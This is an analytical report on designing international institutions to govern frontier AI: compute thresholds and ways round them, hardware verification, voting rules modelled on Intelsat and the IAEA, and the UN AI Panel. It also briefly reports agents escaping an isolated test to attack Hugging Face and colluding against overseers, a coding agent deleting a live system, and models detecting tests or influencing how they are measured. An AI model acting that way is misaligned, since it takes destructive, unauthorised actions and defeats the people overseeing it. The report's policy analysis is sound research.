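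The first, a Commission on Frontier AI, would assess evidence much as the IPCC does. For one IPCC assessment, 234 scientists drew on 14,000 papers, but there was still little research on the risks of advanced AI. Governments might also politicise the work, and Ho and colleagues thought a less formal panel might respond faster.

An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help governments apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. But international standard-setting is slow, and states may see no reason to join. The organization would also struggle to decide which systems to cover, because billions of people already use AI and a frontier model can be outdated and widely available within a year.

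A Frontier AI Collaborative would acquire or develop advanced AI for countries that lack it. Ho and colleagues doubted that access would help much without education and infrastructure, and warned that the collaborative might spread dangerous capabilities along with useful ones. The last body, an AI Safety Project, would bring leading researchers together and give them computing power and access to companies' models. Companies might refuse access for fear that someone would copy the models, and the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they may be most useful.

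Only the Governance Organization would have to write binding standards for systems that do not exist yet. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) works out a version of this body in detail, modelled on aviation. ICAO audits how well each state supervises its airlines, and the United States can ban a country's airlines if that country's supervision falls short of ICAO standards. An International AI Organization would similarly certify states rather than companies. Each state would regulate its own developers, and the organisation would check that the state had adopted the standards and could enforce them.

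Trade restrictions would give states a reason to comply. Members would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to export AI chips to them. The organisation could require states to impose these restrictions to be certified. Members would then punish violators by default, without having to find the political will each time. But if one large market left, others might drop their restrictions too, and the whole arrangement might collapse.

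The scheme suits unknown systems fairly well, because an auditor can judge whether a regulator has experts, legal powers and a record of using those powers without knowing what the next model will do. It also limits how many trade secrets an international body learns. But it applies only to civilian AI, and it assumes that states can agree on minimum standards. Import bans would also be harder to enforce than in aviation, because a customs officer cannot easily tell which AI helped to design a product, whereas an airport can turn away a plane.

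### What the rules apply to

Rules can apply to uses of AI, to models, to computing power or to companies. The EU AI Act applies to both uses and models. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares a high-risk AI system to a supersonic aircraft and a powerful general-purpose model to a jet engine that could go into many kinds of machine.

Rules about uses may last longest, since banks will still lend money and employers will still hire people whatever AI can do. But these rules would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which happened before anyone had put the agents to use. Rules about models can apply earlier. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the AI Act may cover even models that a company never releases to the public. However, it is hard to decide what counts as one model when developers keep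 refining it or combine it with others.

Computing power is easier to define. Engineers can count the operations, large training runs need buildings full of chips and a lot of electricity, and governments can deny people access to the chips. But the same chips run climate simulations and drug research, so a rule about chips can burden people who are not building frontier AI.

A rule about companies can require secure buildings, trained staff and emergency procedures before anyone knows what the next model will be like, but it does little about a thief who copies the model. Trager and colleagues therefore propose licensing models trained with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A company trying to avoid a licence would then also need a data centre operator willing to break the law.

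### What triggers a duty

The current text of the AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 51*, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks, try to make it misbehave in tests, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Commission's guidelines also use a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP to help decide whether a model is general-purpose, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. Elsewhere, 10²⁶ FLOP has become the usual trigger for extra scrutiny, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

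A compute threshold can apply to a model that does not exist yet. The developer knows roughly how much computation it plans to use, so a regulator can intervene before training begins. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends thresholds for this reason, while accepting that they are an indirect measure of risk.

Developers can get around thresholds on training computation in at least four ways, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which draws on work by Pistillo and Villalobos. They can improve an existing model with further training, which typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original computation. They can train a small model to imitate a large one, or enlarge a model after its first training. They can also let a finished model use more computation on each answer, which a limit on training does not count. A company could train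 a large model above the threshold, never release it, and sell a smaller imitation that falls below the threshold. If Andrš is right about unreleased models, the AI Act may still cover the large one.

Revenue can also trigger rules, as it does in a 2026 Illinois law. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, covers developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP of computation and puts its heaviest duties on those with revenue above $500 million a year. A revenue threshold spares universities and start-ups, and better algorithms do not make it obsolete. But it can miss a well-funded laboratory that trains a dangerous model before selling anything, or a government laboratory, which may have no sales at all.

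Tested capabilities are closest to what regulators worry about. They are the underlying legal criterion in the AI Act, and exceeding the 10²⁵ threshold only creates a presumption that a model meets it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. But testers need a model to test and must know which abilities to look for, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. A law could reduce these problems by using computation to decide who must run tests and the results to decide what else they must do, though an ability that nobody thought to test for would still go undetected.

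### How a fixed threshold ages

Suppose that better algorithms divide the computation needed for a given capability by *r* each year. A model as capable as one that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today will then need, after *t* years,

10²⁵ / *r*ᵗ FLOP.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) and *An International Agreement* both use a rate of about 3, while *The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates from 3 to 60. The table shows the effect of different rates. It includes the training time on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft agreement would leave unmonitored. The times assume that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40 per cent of its rated maximum.

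| Yearly improvement (*r*) | FLOP needed after three years | Training time on 16 chips | Years until the model needs less than 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁵ | 50 years | Never |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²³ | 22 months | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10²² | 12 weeks | 2.6 |
| 60 times | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ | 2 hours | 1.1 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, within three years developers could match a model trained at today's threshold for the EU's extra duties, using less than a twentieth of the computation. At 6 times a year, they would need less computation than even the EU's lower threshold for general-purpose models.

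The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 20 a year, which compounds to a factor of 8,000 over three years, so nobody can set a threshold now and know what it will cover in 2029. The rate may also change. AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress, and limits on computing power could slow it down. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers need computing power to test new algorithms.

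Ansari reports that the amount of computation used for frontier models has doubled about every six months, which would mean a 64-fold increase over three years. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

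Some researchers cited by Ansari would raise the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, while *The Closing Window* argues that it must come down once developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it. These proposals serve different aims. A regulator that wants to supervise only the few most advanced developers should raise the threshold as the frontier moves, but one that wants to prevent anyone from training a model with a particular dangerous ability has to lower it, and will eventually be regulating ordinary businesses and university laboratories. *The Closing Window* concludes that governing AI through computing power would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train such a model.

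Regulators could also count the computation a model uses when it runs. That would address one of the four loopholes, but *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that the new limit would become outdated in the same way, because better algorithms also reduce the computation needed to run capable models.

### What inspectors can check

For now, regulators mostly rely on what developers tell them. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their developers. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Later that month, the Commission asked more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, about their safety and security measures. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that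 the Commission was reviewing their answers in October and could draw on a scientific panel of 60 experts. But Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to confirm how much computation a developer used.

Ansari assesses 20 methods that governments could use to monitor AI hardware, verify claims about it or enforce limits. The table gives examples from each level of readiness.

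| Readiness | Methods |
|---|---|
| Available now | Cloud companies' billing records, rough monitoring of electricity use, inspections of data centres, export controls |
| Needs engineering | Identity checks on cloud customers, a register of chips, software that locates chips |
| Needs research | Counters built into chips, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, remote off-switches |
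| Speculative | Locks that open only when several governments approve a training run |

Some of the simpler methods work surprisingly well. Software has recognised AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic with 95 per cent accuracy, though only when nobody was trying to fool it. To locate a chip, a trusted server sends it a coded message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves the chip is nearby. A worldwide network would need several dozen servers and might cost less than $1 million over several years.

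Proving what a chip has computed is much harder. In one proposed method, the developer saves copies of the model during training, and inspectors later repeat parts of the process to check that the results match. Nobody has yet made this secure and efficient enough for a treaty. Counters on chips also exist only as designs and as adaptations of features meant for other purposes. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls, and that the new chips would take another four years to spread widely enough. If work had begun when Ansari's paper appeared in April 2026, the controls would be in place between late 2031 and early 2034.

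The methods a treaty most needs are therefore the least ready. An inspectorate founded now could visit declared data centres, count chips and read electricity meters, but it could not easily confirm what the chips were doing. MIRI's draft relies heavily on such visits, counts and meter readings, which makes it more practical than proposals for automatic controls but also more intrusive.

Developers could also split training into separate runs or spread it across distant sites. By one calculation, a developer could in theory hide the training of BLOOM, a language model that took about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, as 58 separate runs of 10²² FLOP. Start-ups have already trained fairly small models over ordinary internet connections between continents. Nobody knows whether this approach can keep up with the most advanced models, but if it can, large data centres will become a less reliable sign of advanced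 AI.

Ansari suggests that hardware controls can deter companies without being unbreakable, as long as cheating costs more than complying. A government could take a chip apart in a laboratory and alter it, but doing this to thousands of chips would be implausibly expensive, and inspectors could look for the damage. A government that built a secret weakness into chips at the factory would be a greater threat. Off-switches also raise a political problem, because whoever controls them gains power over every country that buys the chips.

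These ratings come from a review of published work rather than from experiments. Where sources disagreed, Ansari used the more cautious rating, so some methods may be closer to being usable than their ratings in the table indicate.

Outsiders can do some monitoring without special chips or the developers' cooperation. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts about how to detect AI systems that operate outside human control. In December 2025, for example, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business received a routine bug to fix, decided to delete and rebuild the live system, and caused a 13-hour outage. The paper recommends collecting conversations that users publish, watching for unexpected connections between computers, and comparing what an AI tells its operators with what it does. But Bollinger and colleagues say public information alone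 cannot reveal a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, and nobody has tested their methods on a confirmed case.

They want an international monitoring body that is independent of AI companies. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that by early October the EU was backing a call by Norway and Finland for something similar. Such a body could start with methods that already work.

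### How members can change the rules

Since some of the first rules will be wrong, the procedure for changing them may matter more than the rules. States have used several such procedures.

A framework convention with later protocols worked for the ozone layer, but a state can join a convention and refuse its protocols. The United States ratified the UN's climate convention of 1992 but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set emission limits for rich countries. A leading AI state could accept a convention on AI safety and reject a protocol that limited its developers.

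States can also put technical details in an annex or similar provisions that members can amend without a new treaty. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals the protocol already covers, and the change binds every member. This is much faster than asking every state to ratify a new text, but it can't be used to add chemicals. To limit HFCs, a group of chemicals that had replaced CFCs, members needed a formal amendment in 2016, which each state had to ratify. An AI annex might likewise let members lower a compute threshold but not replace it with a test of capabilities.

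The AI Act similarly lets the Commission change the 10²⁵ threshold and add other criteria through a delegated act, which does not need a full vote of approval in Parliament. But the Act has no formula for updating the threshold automatically, so companies and governments can argue over every change. A formula would avoid some of these arguments, but someone would have to measure the rate of algorithmic progress. Trager and colleagues warn that developers and their governments may keep the newest methods secret. They add that a regulator could estimate efficiency without seeing the algorithms, by comparing the computation developers report with their models' test scores.

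A sunset clause ends a rule or a power on a set date unless someone renews it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, notes that the Roman Senate could appoint a dictator in an emergency, but for no more than six months. One dictator, Cincinnatus, resolved a military crisis and resigned after 16 days. The limit depended on other Romans' ability to punish a dictator who stayed, and modern governments have often extended emergency powers well beyond the emergency. In an AI institution, it may be more likely that rules or powers end while they are still needed. A company that dislikes a rule can wait for it to expire, and if members must renew the institution by consensus, any one of them can end it. Founders could avoid this by letting the institution continue unless a majority votes to end it, though bad rules would then last longer.

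The last procedure is a commitment that takes effect only after a specified test result. For example, a developer might have to restrict access to any model that could carry out a serious cyberattack by itself. Founders could agree on such a rule before knowing when, or whether, anyone would build that model. Anthropic did something similar in 2026 when it limited its model Claude Mythos to selected partners because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. But Anthropic decided for itself how to respond to the evidence, and another company might have released the model. A binding rule would need an independent tester and an agreed pass mark.

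It would also need a deadline, because anyone who opposes the duty could delay the test. The European Commission included one when it proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The duties would have started 6 or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, but no later than fixed dates in 2027 and 2028 (Borg Bugeja, 2026, *Digital Omnibus On AI Proposal*).

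### Systems that exceed their overseers

All these procedures assume that people can tell when an AI system has broken a rule or a rule has failed. Rost, who runs an organisation that studies how to govern advanced AI, argues that they may lose this ability. Theories of government assume that those who govern and those they govern have roughly similar mental capacity, which Rost calls cognitive comparability. Legislators know less about money than central bankers do, but they can still follow inflation, question the bank's governor and appoint a new one.

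Rost's main example is a superintelligent AI that has limited authority over people, under a constitution that lets them switch it off. Rost tests this arrangement against six conditions, including accountability and the ability to correct mistakes, and finds that it fails four for structural reasons, however it is implemented. The most important finding is that safeguards which normally work separately would fail together, because understanding the system's reasons, judging its performance and contesting its decisions all require an ability to evaluate it that people would no longer have. Rost extends the point to AI that people govern, wherever its capabilities grow faster than the tools for interpreting it.

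This extension is weaker than the main case, because overseers can enforce some limits without understanding the system. An inspector can count chips, and a regulator can refuse permission for a training run or cut a data centre's network connection. These limits depend on security, and they fail if the AI can get around them, as OpenAI's agents did when they reached Hugging Face from a supposedly isolated test.

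People may also be able to understand more than Rost expects. Rost distinguishes reasoning that people cannot see, which better tools might reveal, from reasoning they could not follow even if they saw all of it. Only the second kind permanently prevents oversight. Nobody has shown that superintelligent reasoning would be of that kind, and Rost accepts that the conclusions would change substantially if the problem turned out to be the first kind. Mathematicians can often check proofs they could never have found, but a plan for an economy has no proof to check, and its mistakes might take years to appear.

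Overseers could instead judge a system by its results, as doctors do when they prescribe a drug that works for reasons nobody fully understands. Rost replies that a far more capable system could anticipate how people will measure its results and influence the measurements. Some AI models can already tell when they are being tested. Overseers might use other AI systems, and Rost thinks several systems checking one another could ease some of the failures. That would fail if the systems cooperated against their overseers, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack did.

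Rost also discusses the risk that the argument is circular, since a system that by definition exceeds everyone's understanding will fail any standard that requires people to understand it. Rost answers that the six conditions are not rigged, because existing institutions get varied results on them. That is a fair defence of the conditions, but the failure on legitimacy still follows largely from how Rost defines the system. The argument is best read as a warning about what would happen if the gap became wide enough. Rost does not estimate when that might be.

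The founders of a governance institution could write a rule today that nobody may deploy a system the institution's own experts cannot evaluate. They would not need to predict what any future system will do. But the experts would have to recognise when they could not evaluate a system, and be willing to say so while a company waited to release it.

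## Can an institution be kept from serving a few?

The rules that founders write for an AI institution can limit how much influence companies and governments gain over it, but cannot stop them from trying. The table lists the main kinds of rule, whom each restrains, and its likely drawbacks.

| Rule | Whom it restrains | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Any state may join | Founding states | Slower negotiations, and leading states may fear being outvoted |
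| A cap on each member's votes | The largest member | That member's support, if it could do as well alone |
| Limits on how many experts share a nationality or employer | Leading states and large companies | Expertise, since the best-informed people work in a few places |
| Compulsory dues from all members | Rich donors | States may pay late or decline to join |
| A ban on staff moving to or from industry | Companies | Skilled recruits |
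| Outside review of decisions and records | The institution's own officials | Time, and secrecy that companies and states want |

Founders need several of these rules at once. For example, a cap on votes doesn't limit the influence of a company that members all rely on for information, and a state can still block the budget even if the institution is banned from hiring from industry.

### How Intelsat counted votes

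Intelsat, founded in 1964, was an international consortium that built the first global communications satellite system. The United States had the technology and money to build it alone. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) why the United States chose partners instead. The US government wanted goodwill in developing countries during the Cold War, and it did not want the telephone company AT&T to build a private network that mainly served rich countries.

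American officials kept the UN and developing countries out of the negotiations. They feared that the Soviet Union would delay the talks, and they expected poorer states to demand one vote each. They also insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight to the Europeans.

Each member's votes equalled its quota, the percentage of the costs it paid. Negotiators based the quotas on estimates of international telephone traffic and also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, so calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico raised the American share. The founding treaty, reprinted as the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gave the United States 61.0 per cent, Britain 8.4, France and West Germany 6.1 each, and 15 other countries the remaining 18.4. Forethought puts the American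 share at 60.1 per cent, which is probably a slip.

The committee that ran Intelsat tried to decide unanimously. When it failed, most questions needed only a majority of the votes cast. The United States had that majority by itself, although members with at least 8.5 other votes had to attend. Fourteen kinds of decision, including the choice of satellite, the budget and large contracts, needed 12.5 votes more than the largest member had. At the start this meant

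61.0 + 12.5 = 73.5 votes out of 100.

The other members had 39 votes between them, so they could never pass such a decision without the United States. The United States needed 12.5 of those 39. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5, so the United States also needed at least 4 from Europe. But for some decisions about getting the first satellites working, the requirement fell from 12.5 to 8.5 after 60 days without agreement. The United States could then pass the decision with only those three allies, so Europe could delay it but not block it.

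In practice the committee made most decisions unanimously, according to Forethought. This may mean the Americans compromised, or that smaller members saw little point in forcing votes they would lose.

When new members joined, everyone's quota shrank in proportion, but the newcomers' quotas could not exceed 17 per cent in total. The American share could therefore never fall below

61.0 × 0.83 = 50.6 per cent.

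However many states joined, the United States would keep its majority until the members replaced the treaty.

### The renegotiation

In return, the other members got a promise that these terms would be temporary. The target was to have a new agreement in force by January 1970. The treaty required the committee to report on permanent arrangements by the start of 1969, and it required the United States to call a conference on them. But the old rules would continue until a new agreement replaced them, so any delay favoured the Americans. The members signed the new agreement in 1971, and it took effect in February 1973, three years late.

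| | From 1964 | From 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest member's share of votes | 61%, and never below 50.6% | At most 40% |
| Important decisions | 12.5 votes beyond the largest member's, or 8.5 in some cases after 60 days | Four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all governors but three |
| Could the United States block these alone? | Yes | No |
| Manager | Comsat, an American company | Intelsat itself, after a transition that ended in 1979 |

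Under the 1971 text, published online by the Aerospace Corporation (2021), a Board of Governors replaced the committee. If a governor's share of the votes rose above 40 per cent, the other governors divided the excess equally. A governor with 40 per cent could still deny the others a two-thirds majority. But the Board could also pass a proposal with the support of all but three governors, whatever their share, so the United States now needed three allies to be sure of blocking a proposal.

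Smaller members gained in two other ways. Five or more from the same region could together claim a seat on the Board, however little they had invested, though only five seats could be filled this way. Each state had one vote in an Assembly that met every two years. The Assembly decided on amendments but mostly gave advice on policy.

The renegotiation reduced the United States' advantage as founder, but only after the country had used it for the decisions it cared about most. The United States held a majority of the votes for eight and a half years, and Comsat managed the system for almost fifteen. In the first five years, Intelsat chose the high-orbit satellites that the American government preferred, launched the first one and achieved global coverage. Abbott Washburn, an American negotiator, told the COMSAT History Project that for six years the organisation had been "very much a creature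 of the United States". According to Forethought, American officials knowingly gave up later influence for speed and early control.

The promise to renegotiate still seems to have had some effect. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, which would have strengthened Europe's position. But when the United States accepted the 40 per cent cap in 1971, its partners still depended on American rockets, and Europe would not have its own launcher until 1979.

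Countries that had no part in the negotiations benefited too. Intelsat had to offer service on equal terms, and when competition later forced it to cut prices in rich countries, developing countries got the same cuts. The benefit lasted only as long as the leading members wanted to provide it. Rich countries lost interest once the Cold War was over and competitors offered other services, and Intelsat was privatized in 2001.

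### An Intelsat for AI

Forethought's 2025 report argues that Intelsat is a better model than many people realise for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). It argues that weighted voting could give American allies real influence on terms that Washington might accept. It doesn't claim that such a project is desirable.

Forethought's working note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) would give the United States 52 per cent of the shares. Eight other founders (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would share 15 per cent. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models would together receive 10 per cent, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Votes would be proportional to shares, except that companies could not vote.

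Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have alone. Major ones, such as what values to train into a system or whether to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. How much the two-thirds rule restrains the United States depends on which shares carry votes. If all of them did, the United States and its eight co-founders would together have 67 per cent, barely enough. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and their shares carried no votes, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, and only the need for five other founders to agree would restrain it.

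In the note, Forethought concedes that this membership is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but defends it as perhaps the only feasible alternative to one country making every decision. Countries that kept training frontier models outside the project would lose access to AI-related trade. Shareholders would profit from the systems whose deployment they voted on, so the project would develop AI as well as oversee it.

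The comparison with Intelsat is weakest on timing. A country with early control of AGI might be able to avoid a later negotiation, which nobody could do with an early communications satellite. Forethought itself says that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if it expects its lead to grow. The note's draft treaty would allow up to five years after AGI arrives, or until 2045 if that is sooner, to agree on permanent arrangements, and by then the partners might have little to bargain with.

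Forethought proposes adding physical safeguards to the votes. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut the centres down. The project would also encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could run the model unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. Intelsat never needed such safeguards, because its members generally obeyed its rules. They would protect partners against a founder that ignored a vote, but Ansari's review of AI hardware rated similar locks on training runs as speculative.

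### Reserved seats at the IAEA

The IAEA's founders wanted the support of states with nuclear technology but did not give them a majority on the agency's 35-member Board of Governors. In practice, the outgoing Board designates 13 members as the most advanced in nuclear technology, either in the world or in their region. The General Conference, in which every member state has a vote, elects the other 22. Each Board member has one vote, and none has a veto. Baruch's 1946 plan had also refused to allow a veto over punishments.

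The elected members can outvote the designated ones on most questions, which need a simple majority. A budget needs two-thirds, or 24 votes if everyone is present, so the elected members need the support of at least two designated members to pass one. The Board can still act against the wishes of great powers. In June 2025 it found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, although Russia and China voted against.

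Reserved seats give an institution expertise and give powerful states a reason to stay. But someone has to decide which states are advanced, and that decision can be political. South Africa had the most advanced nuclear programme in Africa in 1977, but the Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency gave its designated seat to Egypt because of opposition to apartheid. The test for an AI board would be even less settled. The Netherlands, for example, would rank high if the test included chipmaking machines and much lower if it counted only frontier models.

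Reserved seats are also hard to change. In 1999 the agency's members approved an amendment that would enlarge the Board to 43 seats, but a quarter-century later it had not taken effect because too few states had ratified it. If the founders of an AI institution reserved seats for the countries leading in AI in 2026, those countries might keep their seats long after others had overtaken them.

### Who approves the science

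Whoever controls a scientific panel's wording can protect themselves, even though the panel has no inspectors to misuse. At the IPCC, governments accept the long scientific chapters as a whole but approve the short summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. The scientists who wrote the chapters attend and can object to wording that their evidence does not support.

This procedure restrains scientists who might overstate their findings, and makes it awkward for governments to reject a summary they have approved. It also lets a government remove material it dislikes. In Berlin in 2014, governments cut graphs showing emissions by country income group from one summary, because some feared others would use the graphs against them in climate negotiations. The graphs stayed in the longer report, which far fewer people read. A similar procedure for AI might let the United States or China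 remove a comparison of how safe their companies' models are.

The UN's Scientific Panel on AI avoids this by not requiring government approval, and relies instead on rules about its members. The UN General Assembly allowed no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation and no employees of the UN system. Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing country.

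The Secretary-General chose 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates (United Nations, 2026). According to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*, the United States and Germany each had two nominees, and Saint Kitts and Nevis was among the countries with one. The United States therefore has one-twentieth of the seats, although it has three-quarters of the known computing power in large AI clusters.

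The limit on affiliation prevents any one company from filling the Panel, but it doesn't prevent the industry as a whole from doing so. Twenty companies with two employees each could have taken every seat. Nothing like that happened, and the United Nations' *Panel Members* lists people from universities, civil society, governments and the private sector. But this mix is due more to the people who made the selection than to the rule.

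The Panel's rules are weakest on appointment. Two UN agencies and the UN's technology office reviewed the candidates, the Secretary-General drew up one list, and the Assembly voted on it. This stopped governments from appointing loyal experts directly, but it gave a great deal of discretion to UN officials, who rejected more than 98 per cent of the candidates. The Inquirer reports that the American representative complained of "the nontransparent way" they had chosen the Panel. She also said that the United States would not give up authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. Publishing the reasons for the choices would answer her complaint about transparency, but probably not her objection to authoritarian influence.

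Other scientific bodies disclose more or have clearer procedures. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* notes that the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable database, and that the IPCC keeps declarations confidential but has a standing committee review them. The EU's panel of 60 AI experts also publishes each member's declaration, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

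The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, notes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the UN resolution did not say how the Panel would decide its working methods, because governments could not agree on detailed principles. At the IPCC, all member states meet to set the rules on conflicts of interest and report approval. Leaving these matters open let the Panel start sooner, but it also left outsiders with fewer written rules to hold the Panel to.

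The pressure to compromise remains even when governments are removed from the approval process. Co-chair Maria Ressa told reporters that when 40 scientists from different backgrounds have to agree, they move towards the centre, and that the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. In the United Nations transcript, she calls the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Her co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, said that making policy recommendations would politicise the Panel's work. A panel protected in this way is harder for one state or company to control, but it may be slow to report a danger that only a few members recognise.

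### Money, staff and access

The UN must publish the voluntary contributions that help fund the Panel. Tech Policy Press objects that three high-income governments and a private fund with roots in technology wealth support a body that warns about the concentration of AI power. Their funding is not evidence that they changed the report, whose warnings about concentration were fairly blunt. But donors can influence future work because they can stop paying.

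Compulsory dues would reduce this dependence without removing it, because a large state can weaken an institution by paying late, even if it has no veto. At the briefing with Ressa and Bengio, Guterres complained that member states do not always pay their UN dues in full or on time. He added that until a reform the day before, the UN had to return unspent money that it had never received.

Institutions also depend on companies for knowledge, as Intelsat depended on Comsat, which managed the system and cast the American votes. As manager, Comsat prepared the budget, recommended the type of satellite, chose most of the contractors and gave other members the information they needed to judge its work. Six of Comsat's fifteen directors represented telephone and other communications carriers, and the US president appointed only three.

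The treaty gave other members some protections. Contracts above $500,000 needed their approval, and they could inspect the accounts and send technicians to help assess designs, though Comsat had to approve each technician. Contractors generally had to disclose inventions made with Intelsat's money, and members could use those inventions in the satellite system without paying royalties.

An AI institution would need similar rights of access to companies' records before any dispute arose. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, cited in *International AI Institutions*, warn that researchers studying digital technology often face restrictions on data, whereas climate scientists have plentiful data and understand the basic mechanisms well. In August 2024 the American AI safety institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major models before and after release. A tester that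 relies on a voluntary agreement may hesitate to publish a finding that could end it.

Staffing presents a similar problem. The British institute's early senior recruits included researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who knew how frontier companies work. A ban on hiring former industry employees would have excluded them. A waiting period before staff could return to industry would have preserved more expertise, though it might still have discouraged some good candidates. Founders could also let staff assess any company except their recent employers, but this works badly when only a few companies build frontier models.

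### The British and American institutes

Even well-chosen founding rules may not last. Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023. Both were part of the executive, Britain's in the government's technology department and America's in a standards agency under the Department of Commerce. Neither had its own law fixing its purpose.

In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. The institute would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. At the same time, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services, so it was becoming a partner of a company whose models its institute tested.

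The American change went further. The Commerce Department's institute was founded to assess the risks of AI companies' products. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it the industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and research. The centre would also help protect American companies from foreign regulation that the department considered burdensome.

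Both institutes kept much of their technical work after they were renamed. The British one was still testing frontier models in 2026 and measuring how fast they were improving at cyberattacks. In January 2026 the American one asked the public for advice on securing AI agents. Both also kept the skills and working relationships they had built, which supports the argument for early practice. But people concerned about discrimination by AI lost an official tester in Britain, although the risk remained.

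The new mandates do not prove that companies captured either institute. Both countries had elected new governments in 2024, and voters may reasonably expect a new government to change policy. A statute requiring a legislative vote on such changes would have slowed them and made ministers defend them in public. It would probably also have delayed the institutes' creation and could have kept them working on outdated problems.

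The UN Panel has a little more protection. Its members' terms run until February 2029, so a new Secretary-General cannot simply replace them, and they can speak freely while the Panel lasts. But the Assembly could end the Panel before then, when it reviews the Global Digital Compact.

### Keeping the leading states in

The rules that best protect outsiders are often the ones leading states have most reason to refuse. A government with the strongest AI companies gives up more by accepting one vote per state than a government with no AI companies does. If the leading state stays out, the institution may be fair to its members but unable to inspect the most important companies.

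Founders who make concessions to powerful states cannot be sure those states will stay, either. The IPCC gives every government a say over each line of its summaries, yet in January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from it. American officials also opposed the UN's AI Panel, which has no power over anyone. Forethought plausibly assumes that the United States would join a project it largely controlled, but a government that expects to win alone may still refuse.

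One compromise is to give the leading state extra votes at first, as Intelsat did, but reduce them on a fixed date unless most other members agree to extend them. Unlike under Intelsat, stalled negotiations would then favour the other members. A leader that expected its advantage to fade might accept this in exchange for early influence, as the United States did in 1964. But other states have most reason to fear a leader that expects to pull further ahead, and such a leader probably would not accept these terms.

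Founders could also require two majorities, one weighted by AI capability and one that counted each state equally. Neither the leading states nor the rest could then impose a decision on the other, but they would often deadlock. A deadlock would stop a dangerous training run if developers needed approval first, but would let it continue if the institution had to vote to halt it. The first rule would be safer for outsiders, but the states with the most advanced developers would accept the second much more readily.

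## Will the states and companies that hold the systems accept oversight?

Inspectors can examine a frontier model only if someone gives them access to the data centre, and few people can do so. According to the UN Scientific Panel, the United States and China have 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, and private companies produce about nine in ten notable models. Either government can compel companies on its own territory to cooperate, but no one can force the governments themselves. Guterres said in Bridgetown that power was moving from states "to a small number of companies and persons", allAfrica reports. The two governments still have legal authority over the companies, though they rely on them for much of what they know about the systems.

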